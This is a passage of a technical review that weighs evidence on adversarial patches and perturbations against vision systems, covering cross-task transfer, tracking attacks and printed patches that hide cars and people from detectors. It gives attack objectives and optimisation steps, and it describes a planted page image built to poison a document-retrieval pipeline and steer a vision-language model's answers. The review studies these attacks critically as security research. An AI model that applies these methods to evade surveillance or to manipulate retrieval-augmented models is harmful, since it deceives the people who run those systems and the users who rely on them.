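The AP-GAN study tested no detector, so it does not show whether patches made for retrieval also work on detection. It did try patches on networks other than the ones used to make them, but all of these were landmark search networks. Sharma and colleagues write in their survey that AP-GAN showed "good transferability across detector models and datasets". "Detector models" is probably a slip for retrieval models, since the survey's own table lists only retrieval and re-ID networks as AP-GAN's targets.

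The same table records whether researchers demonstrated their attack in the physical world, with "Yes" for AP-GAN on landmark search and "No" for people and vehicles. The survey also says the patches stayed similarly effective in the physical world when the camera moved. But Zhao and colleagues printed nothing, and when they simulated such changes digitally, the attack often became weaker. The survey is therefore not evidence that AP-GAN works on detectors or in print.

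### Reasons for and against transfer

The main reason to expect a patch to transfer between tasks is that retrieval and detection networks often start from the same backbone. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which both tasks need. If a patch corrupts these features, it could also degrade everything that later layers compute from them.

A patch optimised against a detector may not fool a retrieval network, because it only needs to change the features in ways that lower the detector's scores. Yan and colleagues' TriPatch, for example, targets confidence scores, box positions and non-maximum suppression, none of which a retrieval network has. The patch may barely change the embedding, or it may shift the embeddings of all pictures of the wearer in the same direction, which keeps them close together.

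Damaged features also lead to failure differently in the two tasks. In retrieval, slight damage can be enough to rank an image of the wrong person first, while a detector still reports a person whose score stays above the threshold.

Cropping also makes transfer harder, because the re-ID network receives only the part of the picture inside the detector's box, resized to a fixed input size. The patch therefore appears at a different scale and with different surroundings than in the detector's input. A patch beside the person may disturb the detector but fall outside the crop, where it cannot affect the embedding.

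### Evidence from whole-image perturbations

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tested transfer between detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Their attack gives each target a random wrong label. A target is a pixel in segmentation and a candidate box in detection. The attack then changes the image to lower

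L = Σ over targets of (score of the correct label − score of the wrong label).

The sum excludes targets that the network already gets wrong. The attack stops when no targets are left, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation.

The table shows percentage scores: mAP for the two detectors and mean IoU for the two segmentation networks. Each column represents an attacked network, with its backbone in brackets.

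| Perturbation made on | Detector (ZFNet) | Detector (VGG16) | Segmentation (AlexNet) | Segmentation (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| Detector (ZFNet) | 5.1 | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 |
| Detector (VGG16) | 55.0 | 7.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| Segmentation (AlexNet) | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0 | 54.1 |
| Segmentation (VGG16) | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1 |

A perturbation made on one of the two VGG16 networks lowered the score of the other, which performs a different task, by about 12 points. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the drop caused by a perturbation made on the attacked network itself. When both the task and the backbone differed, the drop was at most 4 points. A perturbation made on the ZFNet detector lowered the VGG16 detector's score by only about 2 points, so sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task.

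Xie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of their perturbations as a control. The shuffled versions lowered the scores by less than half a point, so the damage depended on the pattern rather than the amount of noise. Adding together the perturbations from all four networks made the attack transfer better. In a test on only 110 images, the sum lowered the mAP of an unfamiliar detector with a ResNet101 backbone from 80.2% to 64.5%, while the single perturbations left it between 73.9% and 77.1%.

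A year later, *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018) found no transfer from classifiers to detectors. Gurbaxani and Mishra altered images with three well-known attacks on classifiers (FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and ran the results through Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The attacks had no visible effect on the detections. The paper supports this with example images but no table of detection scores.

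They attribute the result to cropping, because a detector classifies objects inside boxes. In one example, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a dog "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing a single row of pixels lowered this to 50.25%, and slightly more cropping brought back a dog label. But this explanation fits poorly with Faster R-CNN, which computes features from the whole picture before cutting regions out of the feature maps, and with RetinaNet, which predicts boxes without a cropping stage. The perturbations were probably fragile in general, since rotating the picture by one degree also undid them, and an image that fooled a ResNet50 classifier didn't fool a VGG16 one.

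### Dispersion reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, designed an attack specifically to transfer between tasks. It uses no labels and ignores the network's final output. Instead, it evens out the responses in one of the middle layers, much as lowering the contrast of a photograph makes its objects harder to recognise. If F(x′) is the feature map of the altered image x′ at the chosen layer, the attack solves

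min over x′ of std(F(x′)), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here std is the standard deviation,

std(a) = √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1)),

where ā is the mean of the n responses. For example, the responses 0, 0, 8 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. If the attack changes them to 2, 2, 3 and 1, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation falls to 0.8 and the strong response that marked an object is gone.

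The attack repeats four steps, usually 100 times:

1. run the image through a public classifier up to the chosen layer;
2. calculate the standard deviation of the responses there;
3. change the pixels in the direction that lowers it;
4. clip every pixel to within 16 of the 255 brightness steps of its original value.

Lu and colleagues also explain why this should harm any task. Suppose a later layer computes a score as a weighted sum of the responses a, with weights w. A small reduction in dispersion then changes the score by an amount proportional to

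−Cov(w, a) / std(a).

A score is usually high because strong responses coincide with large weights. This makes their covariance positive, so the patch lowers the score, whether it is for a class, a box or a piece of text. The score may not fall far enough to cross a threshold, however.

The table shows detection mAP on COCO under attacks made on a VGG16 classifier. PGD is an ordinary attack on the classifier's label.

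| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 small steps | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| PGD, 100 larger steps | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Dispersion reduction was the strongest method in 25 of 30 comparisons on COCO and Pascal VOC. It reduced average mAP to 12.8%, compared with 16.7% for the best alternative. Ordinary attacks on classifiers also severely harmed detectors, contrary to what Gurbaxani and Mishra found, so most of the damage did not require dispersion reduction's new loss.

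Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the disagreement. FGSM takes a single step, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's label. Lu and colleagues optimised for up to 100 steps within a fixed limit, and in their tests the longer version of PGD did more damage than the shorter one. No study has compared the two sets of attacks under the same conditions.

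Lu and colleagues then submitted altered images to four Google Cloud Vision services, whose networks they did not know. They used 100 images from each dataset and counted Google's answers for the unaltered images as correct, so every score without an attack is 100. The table shows the scores after attacks made on VGG16. MI-FGSM and DIM attack the classifier's label and were designed to transfer between models.

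| What Google's service returned | MI-FGSM | DIM | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the whole image, accuracy | 41 | 39 | 23 |
| Objects with boxes, mAP | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Warning of explicit content, accuracy | 62 | 57 | 35 |
| Position of text, AP | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 |
| Words in the text, accuracy | 15.9 | 16.1 | 4.1 |

One perturbation method, applied to a public classifier, disrupted four unfamiliar commercial services, though none of the tasks was retrieval. The comparison does not include random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage such noise would also have caused.

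### Why patches may behave differently

Dispersion reduction has to flatten the responses across the whole image, which a patch can't do from one region. A patch against retrieval often raises the dispersion instead, by adding a few very strong responses. Like a patch made for a classifier, it may therefore leave a detector's other boxes intact.

The failure of a faint perturbation does not show that a patch would fail. A one-degree rotation defeated Gurbaxani and Mishra's perturbations, but attackers can change a patch's pixels far more and optimise it to withstand larger rotations.

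An adversarial patch on a person also covers part of them, so it can seem to transfer between tasks even when a plain sticker would have reduced performance on both just as much.

### Encoders that serve several tasks

Transfer is most plausible when two systems use exactly the same features. This is increasingly common because developers build many applications on a few public encoders, such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and the DINO models, trained on images without labels. A developer can leave such an encoder unchanged and train only a small network on top of it for each task.

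Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the encoder without using any of the networks on top. If f(x) is the encoder's output for an image x, and μ is the average output over many images, they solve

min over x′ of cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ).

Subtracting μ matters because some encoders give all images similar outputs, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. The perturbations were very faint, typically changing brightness by about 2.5 of the 255 steps.

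On the "Easy" setting of the revised Oxford benchmark, the attack lowered retrieval mAP from 82.1% to 0.6% for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest. The next table shows, in per cent, how attacks made for one task affected another when both tasks used the smallest model unchanged.

| Perturbation | Classification accuracy | Segmentation, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
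| Made for classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Made for segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Made against the encoder alone | 0.1 | 11.6 |

Transfer was much stronger here than between the separately trained networks of Xie and colleagues, but it was uneven. The attack on classification did most of the possible damage to segmentation, while the attack on segmentation did only about 60% of the possible damage to classification. Transfer therefore has to be tested separately in each direction.

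The advantage largely disappears if developers retrain the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the public DINOv2 model and applied them to versions adapted to classify ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was 0.2% when the encoder was unchanged, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters alone, and 92.4% after training that updated all the parameters. Training a detector often changes its backbone, so two systems that began with the same public encoder may no longer share a weakness.

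Pulfer and colleagues did not test a detector, and they note that their perturbations fail when the image is resized or flipped. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a single perturbation against CLIP and similar encoders harms classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, a list that also leaves out object detection.

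AdvEncoder and AdvCLIP, both from 2023, showed that patches can attack such encoders. But no patch study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured one patch's effect on both retrieval and detection through CLIP or DINO. Researchers have tended to study the tasks separately. For instance, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) discusses retrieval, detection and re-ID under separate headings.

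### An attack on document search

Results for CLIP do not necessarily apply to newer embedding models. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked systems that answer questions from a collection of page images. An embedding model finds the page closest to the question, and a vision-language model reads the page and writes an answer. The attacker adds one altered page to the collection. This is again a faint perturbation of a whole image (at most 8/255 per pixel), but it has to succeed at two tasks, so the attack minimises

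L = 2 L_R + L_G.

L_R is low when the page's embedding is close to the embeddings of the targeted questions, and L_G is low when the vision-language model gives the answer the attacker wants.

The table shows how often the altered page ranked first when the attacker knew both models fully. The ranges cover three vision-language models.

| Embedding model | Attack on one chosen question | Attack on all questions |
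|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 90 to 98% |
| ColPali | 40 to 60% | 0% |
| GME | 60 to 80% | 0% |

The attack on all questions failed completely on the two newer models by this measure, although the page reached the top five for 5% to 6% of questions with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME. The attack on a single question often succeeded on both models, but that result comes from only five starting pages.

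Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models arrange their embeddings. CLIP places text and images in separate regions, so an image moved into the text region can be closer to almost every question than the real pages are. ColPali and GME mix text and image embeddings, so no single position is close to all questions. CLIP was also the weakest retriever before the attack. It ranked a relevant page first for 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the altered page had less competition.

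The study also tested attacks in which the attacker knew only one of the two models. With the right embedding model and the wrong vision-language model, the page ranked first in 76% of cases, but the answers were no closer to the attacker's than when both models were wrong. With the right vision-language model and the wrong embedding model, the answers were close to the attacker's when the researchers supplied the page directly, but the search never returned it. Success at one task did not carry over to the other, even though both tasks used the same image.

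Pictures with suitable text sometimes worked better than optimised pixels. An image generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a chosen question ranked first in all five trials with the embedding model GME. The attacker needed no access to GME.

### Transfer and knock-on failure

A patch made to fool a detector can make a person search fail without affecting the retrieval network. If the detector misses a person, no crop of that person enters the gallery, so the re-ID network cannot retrieve them. The search fails because of the missed detection, not because the patch transfers from one task to another.

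Suppose a system detects 95% of people and correctly matches 90% of those it detects. It then correctly matches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all people. The table compares two patches that reduce this percentage to about the same level.

| | Share detected | Share of detected people matched correctly | Share found in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Patch that fools the detector | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
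| Patch that fools the re-ID network | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The last column alone doesn't show which network failed. This matters for repairs, because a better detector would solve the problem in the second row but not in the third. It also matters for searches that use whole photographs, such as landmark search, because they may not involve a detector.

Yan and colleagues write that errors in pedestrian detection pass into content-based retrieval and video summaries, and give this as a motivation for studying detectors. This is plausible, but it does not imply that TriPatch would alter an embedding.

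A patch can cause re-ID errors indirectly by shifting the detector's box. If the box contains only the person's legs, the re-ID network receives a poor crop and may give a wrong match, even if the patch is outside the crop. Testing the re-ID network on hand-drawn boxes separates this effect from a direct effect on the embedding.

### Attacks on tracking systems

Multi-object tracking follows several people or vehicles through a video and gives each a lasting identity number. The system detects objects in every frame and links the boxes to existing tracks. It can do this by comparing each box's position with the track's predicted position, and some systems also compare re-ID embeddings. Tracking is therefore the closest available way to study how one attack affects both detection and identity.

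In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), erasing an object's detection box did not change the tracking result. The paper's attack therefore uses a patch to erase the real box and create a false one, slightly displaced in a direction the attacker chooses. The tracker matches the false box to the object, and the track moves away from the object's true path.

*PapMOT* compares attacks on two trackers. ByteTrack runs a separate detector and then links boxes by position. FairMOT uses one network to predict both the boxes and an identity embedding for each object, so its two tasks share a backbone. The study measures confusion of identities as

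identity obfuscation rate = identity switches / maximum possible number of switches.

It also reports a combined score for the loss in detection and tracking quality. The table gives digital results on MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos. Higher values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | FairMOT, combined score | FairMOT, identity obfuscation | ByteTrack, combined score | ByteTrack, identity obfuscation |
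|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues, against detectors | 61.3 | 6.2 | 61.4 | 7.4 |
| Tracklet-Switch, whole-image noise against identity matching | 22.1 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 42.3 |
| PapMOT patch | 76.8 | 46.2 | 94.6 | 79.5 |
| PapMOT patch without its box loss | 50.5 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 7.2 |

The detector patch did considerable damage overall but rarely made either tracker confuse identities. Tracklet-Switch showed the opposite pattern. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) presents it as an attack on the re-ID branch and on the step that links boxes to tracks. Each attack thus mainly harmed the function it targeted, even in FairMOT, where detection and re-ID share a backbone.

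PapMOT achieved both effects because it uses a loss for each. Its box loss makes the detector draw a false box that overlaps the real one, and the tracker may then assign the person's identity to the false box. Without this loss, identity obfuscation fell to about the level of the ordinary detector patch.

These results count against easy transfer from detection to identity, but they do not rule it out. If the detector misses a person entirely, there is no box to receive the wrong identity, so a strong detector patch may cause few identity switches for that reason alone. A tracker can also use position to keep a person's identity when the embedding has changed. The study counts identity switches but does not report how much the patches changed FairMOT's embeddings.

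### A test that would settle the question

A direct test needs pictures that have both boxes and identities for the people in them, so that researchers can score detection and retrieval on the same scenes. Datasets for person search, such as PRW and CUHK-SYSU, provide both. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Make one patch against a detector and another against a re-ID network, with the same size, position and range of random transformations.
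2. Add several control patches of the same size in the same place.
3. Measure how many people the detector misses with each patch, at a stated score threshold and IoU limit.
4. Measure retrieval with each patch on crops drawn by hand, so that missed or misplaced boxes cannot affect the result.
5. Run the full system with the detector's own crops to measure knock-on failure separately.

Researchers should repeat the test with the patch only in the query, only in the gallery, and in both. They should also compare three pairs of networks: two that share an unchanged encoder, two that started from the same encoder but were then trained separately, and two with different backbones. If the patch transfers only in the first pair, shared features are the likely cause.

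The result would be easiest to read as a share of the damage that a patch made for the task can do:

transfer = (score with control − score with the other task's patch) / (score with control − score with the task's own patch).

Suppose re-ID mAP is 80% without a patch, 70% with the strongest control, 60% with the detector patch and 20% with the re-ID patch. Transfer is then (70 − 60) / (70 − 20), or 20%. Pulfer and colleagues use a similar ratio but start from the score on clean images. Their ratio would be (80 − 60) / (80 − 20), or 33%, in this example because it counts the effect of covering the person as transfer.

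The study should test the patches on people and scenes not used to make them, and report the margin of error across people. A detector patch transfers to retrieval if its share is clearly above zero on the hand-drawn crops. Whether a retrieval patch transfers to detection has to be calculated separately, from the detector's misses. Printing a patch and repeating the comparison in front of cameras would be worth the cost only if the patch passes this digital test.

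## Whether printed patches work in front of real cameras

Printed patches can lower a detector's scores in front of a real camera. In some tests they work about as well as the digital versions, and in others they lose most of their effect. Most published tests are small and few include a printed control patch, so the evidence that printed attacks are possible is stronger than the evidence on how often they would succeed.

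### From the file to the detector

A digital test pastes the patch into a finished picture, whereas a printed patch has to work despite the effects of the printer, camera distance, viewing angle, folds in the surface, lighting and the camera's software.

Printers reproduce fewer colours than screens and shift many of them, so attackers often penalise unprintable colours during optimisation. Du and colleagues credit Kurakin and colleagues (2016) with the first physical test. Kurakin's team printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. The attack worked less well on the photographs than on the original files. Jan and colleagues (2019) later trained a network to imitate the combined effect of printer and camera, so that the optimisation could allow for it. To train that network, the attacker first has to print and photograph hundreds of pictures.

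Distance determines how much of the pattern is left in the picture. The size of a patch in the frame is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

The table applies this to a patch 24 cm wide. It assumes a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a detector that shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide.

| Distance | Patch width in the frame | Patch width in the detector's input | Part of the patch in one input pixel |
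|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 720 pixels | 240 pixels | 1 mm |
| 1.5 m | 240 pixels | 80 pixels | 3 mm |
| 5 m | 72 pixels | 24 pixels | 10 mm |
| 9 m | 40 pixels | 13 pixels | 18 mm |

Everything inside one pixel blends into a single colour. A pattern of black and white squares 5 mm wide would still be visible to the detector at 1.5 metres, but at 9 metres each pixel would mix about a dozen squares into grey. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues argue in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) that attackers have paid too little attention to this loss of detail, because much of a patch's effect comes from fine detail. People also become harder to detect with distance even without a patch, so a tester needs a detection score without the patch at every distance.

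A flat patch looks narrower when seen at an angle. It appears at 87% of its full width at 30°, 71% at 45° and 50% at 60°. The random rotations in most optimisation loops only turn the patch within the picture, like a tilted painting on a wall, which doesn't narrow it. Some methods therefore add perspective distortion, as advPattern does for each of its cameras. Testers vary the angle by having the wearer turn or by moving the camera.

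Cloth bends and creases, and an arm or a bag may cover part of the pattern. Attackers simulate these effects by stretching the pattern smoothly with thin-plate splines, adding creases, or wrapping it around a 3D model of a body. Zhu and colleagues blank out a random square of the patch in some training steps so that the attack does not rely on any one part. In digital tests, leaving out this step raised mAP under attack by about one point at most, but they did not measure its effect with a creased or half-covered print.

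Light changes the brightness and contrast of a print. Du and colleagues prepared their patches for this by randomly shifting the brightness by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying the contrast by 0.8 to 1.2. But a camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a patch in deep shade beside a sunlit road may come out much darker than this range covers. Reflections from a glossy surface can also hide the pattern completely.

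The camera then fills in colour values missing from the sensor data, corrects the white balance, removes noise, sharpens edges and usually compresses the image. Two cameras can therefore turn the same print into different pixels. Wei and colleagues (2024) studied how this processing affects patches against person detectors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites their work as evidence that differences between cameras can strongly affect an attack's stability. A result from one camera may not hold for another, even with the same detector.

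Most surveillance systems analyse video, which gives the detector many chances to spot an object. Suppose a patch hides a car in 95% of frames, and the car stays in view for two seconds at 25 frames per second. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so detections tend to cluster. Whether the car escapes detection also depends on whether the system acts on a single detection or waits for several in a row. The per-frame success rate is not enough to predict this, so testers should also count how many complete passes in front of the camera go undetected.

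### Patches on and around cars, seen from above

Du and colleagues filmed printed patches from above in 2021, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* studied the same attack in 2026. In both studies, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead pictures of cars. Both compared a 119 × 84 cm patch on the car's roof with three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide. The 2026 study also tested strips on the left and right sides only.

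The table gives the 2026 study's digital results, in per cent. A higher objectness reduction (AORR) or a lower mAP means a stronger attack. The last two columns show results on test pictures with simulated weather.

| Patch | Objectness reduction | mAP | Objectness reduction, weather | mAP, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2 | – | 34.2 |
| Roof, optimised without weather | 72.6 | 6.0 | 64.1 | 7.1 |
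| Roof, optimised with weather | 53.8 | 4.1 | 54.4 | 6.4 |
| Roof, random pattern | 29.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 | 16.5 |
| Three strips, optimised without weather | 85.5 | 7.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 |
| Three strips, optimised with weather | 79.4 | 4.9 | 71.8 | 6.6 |
| Three strips, random pattern | 20.7 | 27.3 | 10.7 | 18.0 |
| Two strips, optimised without weather | 67.4 | 10.9 | 62.4 | 13.5 |
| Two strips, optimised with weather | 66.5 | 5.5 | 59.4 | 12.3 |
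| Two strips, random pattern | 15.7 | 39.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 |

The study concludes from objectness scores that the three strips work best in the file, where they reduce objectness by 85.51%, and that optimising with simulated weather does not help. The mAP results contradict both conclusions. The roof patch lowered mAP the most under every condition, and patches optimised with simulated weather lowered it more than those optimised without it in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. The roof patch's larger effect may come partly from covering the car, since the random pattern also lowered mAP the most when placed on the roof.

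The simulation was also rather crude. For each picture, the software chose at random between brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change, and applied the effect to both the patch and the scene. Darkening could multiply the brightness by any factor between 0 and 1, so some pictures must have been almost black. The study suggests that different kinds of weather favour different changes to the pattern, and that haze and blur hide it during optimisation. This applies only to simulated weather. Du and colleagues printed only the patches optimised without weather effects and filmed them in sun and shade, so neither study shows how a print performs in rain, fog or snow.

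Another digital test varied the weight of the smoothness term for the three strips. The strips reduced objectness by 33% without the term, about 80% with a moderate weight and 47% with a very heavy one. At the heaviest weight, the strips were almost a single colour but still had more than twice the effect of the random pattern. A random pattern alone is therefore a weak control for strips around a car, and tests should also include a plain strip.

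The 2026 study repeats the printed results of Du and colleagues rather than reporting new measurements. It describes the printing and filming as part of its own experiment, but the heading above the results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores and the total numbers of frames at both sites match theirs. The study therefore does not independently confirm that the printed patches work. Its digital results do broadly reproduce those of Du and colleagues, who found that the roof patch reduced objectness by 71% and the strips by 81%.

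Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They printed the patches on coated paper and used three cars of their own. The next table compares their digital and printed results. It shows printed score ratios (OSR) as reductions, so a ratio of 0.25 becomes 75%. The two measures average the scores in slightly different ways, so small differences between the columns mean little.

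| Site and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
| Street, three strips | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 79% (blue car), 49% (grey car), 25% (white car) |

On the street, the roof patch lost no effectiveness when printed. Its score ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.343, the range quoted in the 2026 study's summary. The ratios in the car park varied much more, from 0.208 to 0.746. On the white and grey cars, the printed patch had no more effect than a random pattern had in digital tests.

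Du and colleagues could not test every combination of conditions, partly because drone flights needed official approval and staff were not always available, so the causes are hard to separate. On the street, the roof patch on the white car worked better in shade than in sun (a ratio of 0.197 against 0.285), while light made almost no difference on the grey car (0.255 and 0.251). Movement weakened the patch on the grey car a little, raising the ratio to 0.343. In the car park, the blue car stood in the shade and the other two in the sun, so the patch's success on the blue car could be due to the car or the light. The white car's ratio in sunlight rose from 0.285 on the street to 0.746 in the car park, but the height and camera also differed between the sites, and Du and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each.

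The finding that printed roof patches work better than printed strips comes from only two cars, both parked on the street in the sun. The ratios were 0.251 for the roof patch and 0.429 for the strips on the grey car, and 0.285 and 0.748 on the white car. A plausible reason given in the 2026 study is that strips on the ground have to line up with the car, and a change of viewpoint or a small placement error disrupts this alignment, whereas a roof patch always stays with the car. The strips are also much narrower than the roof patch, so they may lose more detail at a distance. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

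The 2026 study's stated limitations are that it covers one detector, few vehicles and few places, and leaves out moving shadows and partly covered patches. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018, so the figures do not show how current detectors would respond to the same prints.

### Clustered patterns that survive rescaling

Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that lose less at a distance. They build a patch from clusters of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, that share one colour. A clustering method called SLIC assigns each pixel to the cluster that is nearest in both position and colour:

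D = √(ω × dₛ² + d꜀²),

where dₛ is the distance between the pixel and the cluster's centre, d꜀ is the difference between their colours, and ω sets how much position counts. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its cluster.

Earlier attacks computed the clusters once, before optimisation. Bagley and colleagues recompute them at every step so that the borders can move as the colours change. This requires passing the gradient through the clustering. They assume that a small change in colour does not move a pixel to another cluster, and derive from this that each pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster. If the gradients of four pixels in a cluster are 4, 2, −1 and −1, all four receive a gradient of 1. The optimiser therefore cannot use detail smaller than a cluster, which is the detail a distant camera would lose first.

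They optimised the patches against YOLOv2 with the same pedestrian pictures as Thys and colleagues. Average precision (AP) for people was 100% by definition without a patch. When the patches were added digitally, random noise lowered it to 92.2%, a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method to 25.0%, and two patches clustered during optimisation to 22.2% and 16.3%. Clustering a patch after optimisation gave 30.6%, so the benefit came from clustering during optimisation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were ineffective, and adding more clusters beyond that did not improve them further.

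These numbers make the advantage look more certain than it is. Bagley and colleagues tried up to 216 combinations of settings and do not explain why they chose these two patches for the comparison. They also made a version of Thys and colleagues' patch without the printability term, and AP with this version was 44.6%, almost 20 points higher than with the term. Removing a restriction should not make a patch less effective when it is applied digitally, so the gap suggests that patches made in nearly the same way can differ considerably by chance.

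For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen can display each patch in the same place, and a cardboard figure doesn't change its pose. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below. They used a black screen and random noise as controls. For each frame, they took the highest detection score, then averaged these scores over the frames.

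The clustered patches lowered the scores more than Thys and colleagues' patch did at most distances and angles. The effect of all the optimised patches tended to shrink with distance, as expected from the blending of colours, but it jumped suddenly between neighbouring distances. Bagley and colleagues suspect that the camera's processing and the ambient light caused these jumps. The effect also varied less regularly with angle than they had expected, and some patches still worked from far to the side.

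This set-up compares patterns more fairly than most tests with printed clothes, but it leaves out some of the hardest steps, because a screen emits its own light and has no ink, folds or paper texture. When Bagley and colleagues moved on to real people, both kinds of patch failed in most of the difficult cases, where the person moved or rotated the patch. They also ran physical tests on detectors other than YOLOv2, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, the same patches had lowered AP for two small YOLOv5 models to between 27% and 44%. A patch's digital success against a detector it wasn't designed for is therefore poor evidence that it will work on that detector through a camera.

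### TriPatch and AdvAD in print

Yan and colleagues printed their TriPatch pattern at 24 × 24 cm and tested it on people at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30° to either side. They made 20 attempts for each of the nine combinations. They report high success rates overall, with the best results from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres.

They describe these distances as near, medium and far for surveillance, but many surveillance cameras are several metres from the people they film. With the camera assumed above, the patch would be 80 pixels wide in the detector's input at 1.5 metres and only 13 at 9 metres. At half a metre, the frame would be 64 cm wide, and much of the person would be outside it. Twenty attempts also leave a wide margin of error. If 18 succeeded, the true success rate could be between about 68% and 99%.

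Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear the patches in offices, corridors and places with busy backgrounds. They write that the detector failed completely, although their measurements show that the attack's success varied with angle and distance. They compared wearing a patch only with wearing no patch, not with wearing a printed control.

Zhu and colleagues first tested AdvAD by printing whole photographs that already contained the patch, then photographing the prints. This tests whether the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but it barely tests the effects of distance, viewing angle or light in a real scene, because everything in the print is flat and keeps its original proportions. In a second test, they placed printed patches in real scenes, including on vehicles outdoors, in places with both people and vehicles, and on people indoors.

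The AdvAD paper concludes that its attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in the physical world, but gives no rate or number of attempts. Its only evidence is example pictures with and without the patch. The same is true of its tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, which put patches on the backs and sides of trucks and checked the detections from several viewpoints. The tests used trucks because the patches need a flat surface, so the simulation does not cover the curved bodywork of ordinary cars. Hu and colleagues' T-shirt test is more informative because it reports how often the detector still found the wearer.

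### Simon Weckert's shirt

In September 2026, the artist Simon Weckert showed a green and pink shirt with a pattern designed to hide people from YOLO. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Koebler tried it in front of a camera that drew a box labeled "PERSON" on a large screen. The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took it away, both times Koebler tried it.

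This is a first-hand account by someone outside the project, and switching back and forth makes a coincidence unlikely. But Weckert set up the camera and installed the software himself, and he had optimised the pattern against YOLO. Koebler does not name the version of YOLO or the detection threshold. He also held the shirt up flat instead of wearing it, which avoids most folds and may cover more of the body. Holding up an ordinary shirt in the same way would have been an easy control.

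Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. He says it works on YOLO but does not claim that it works on the police cameras, because the police have not disclosed which software they use. He expects to need a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. That expectation fits the digital tests by Huang and colleagues, in which patterns made on YOLOv2 had little effect on YOLOv12n.

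### Bill Swearingen's patterns and the Flock camera

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, makes patterns under the name noRecognition. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen reports running about 31 million tests and making patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He says the algorithms include software used in systems associated with Flock licence plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI.

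TechSpot gives no success rates, thresholds or control results for the 11 detectors. The number of tests shows how long the search ran, and a long search is likely to find patterns that exploit quirks of the software it uses. Fooling an open-source detector also does not prove that a patch would fool a product based on it, because the company may have retrained the network, and its cameras, thresholds and later processing steps may differ.

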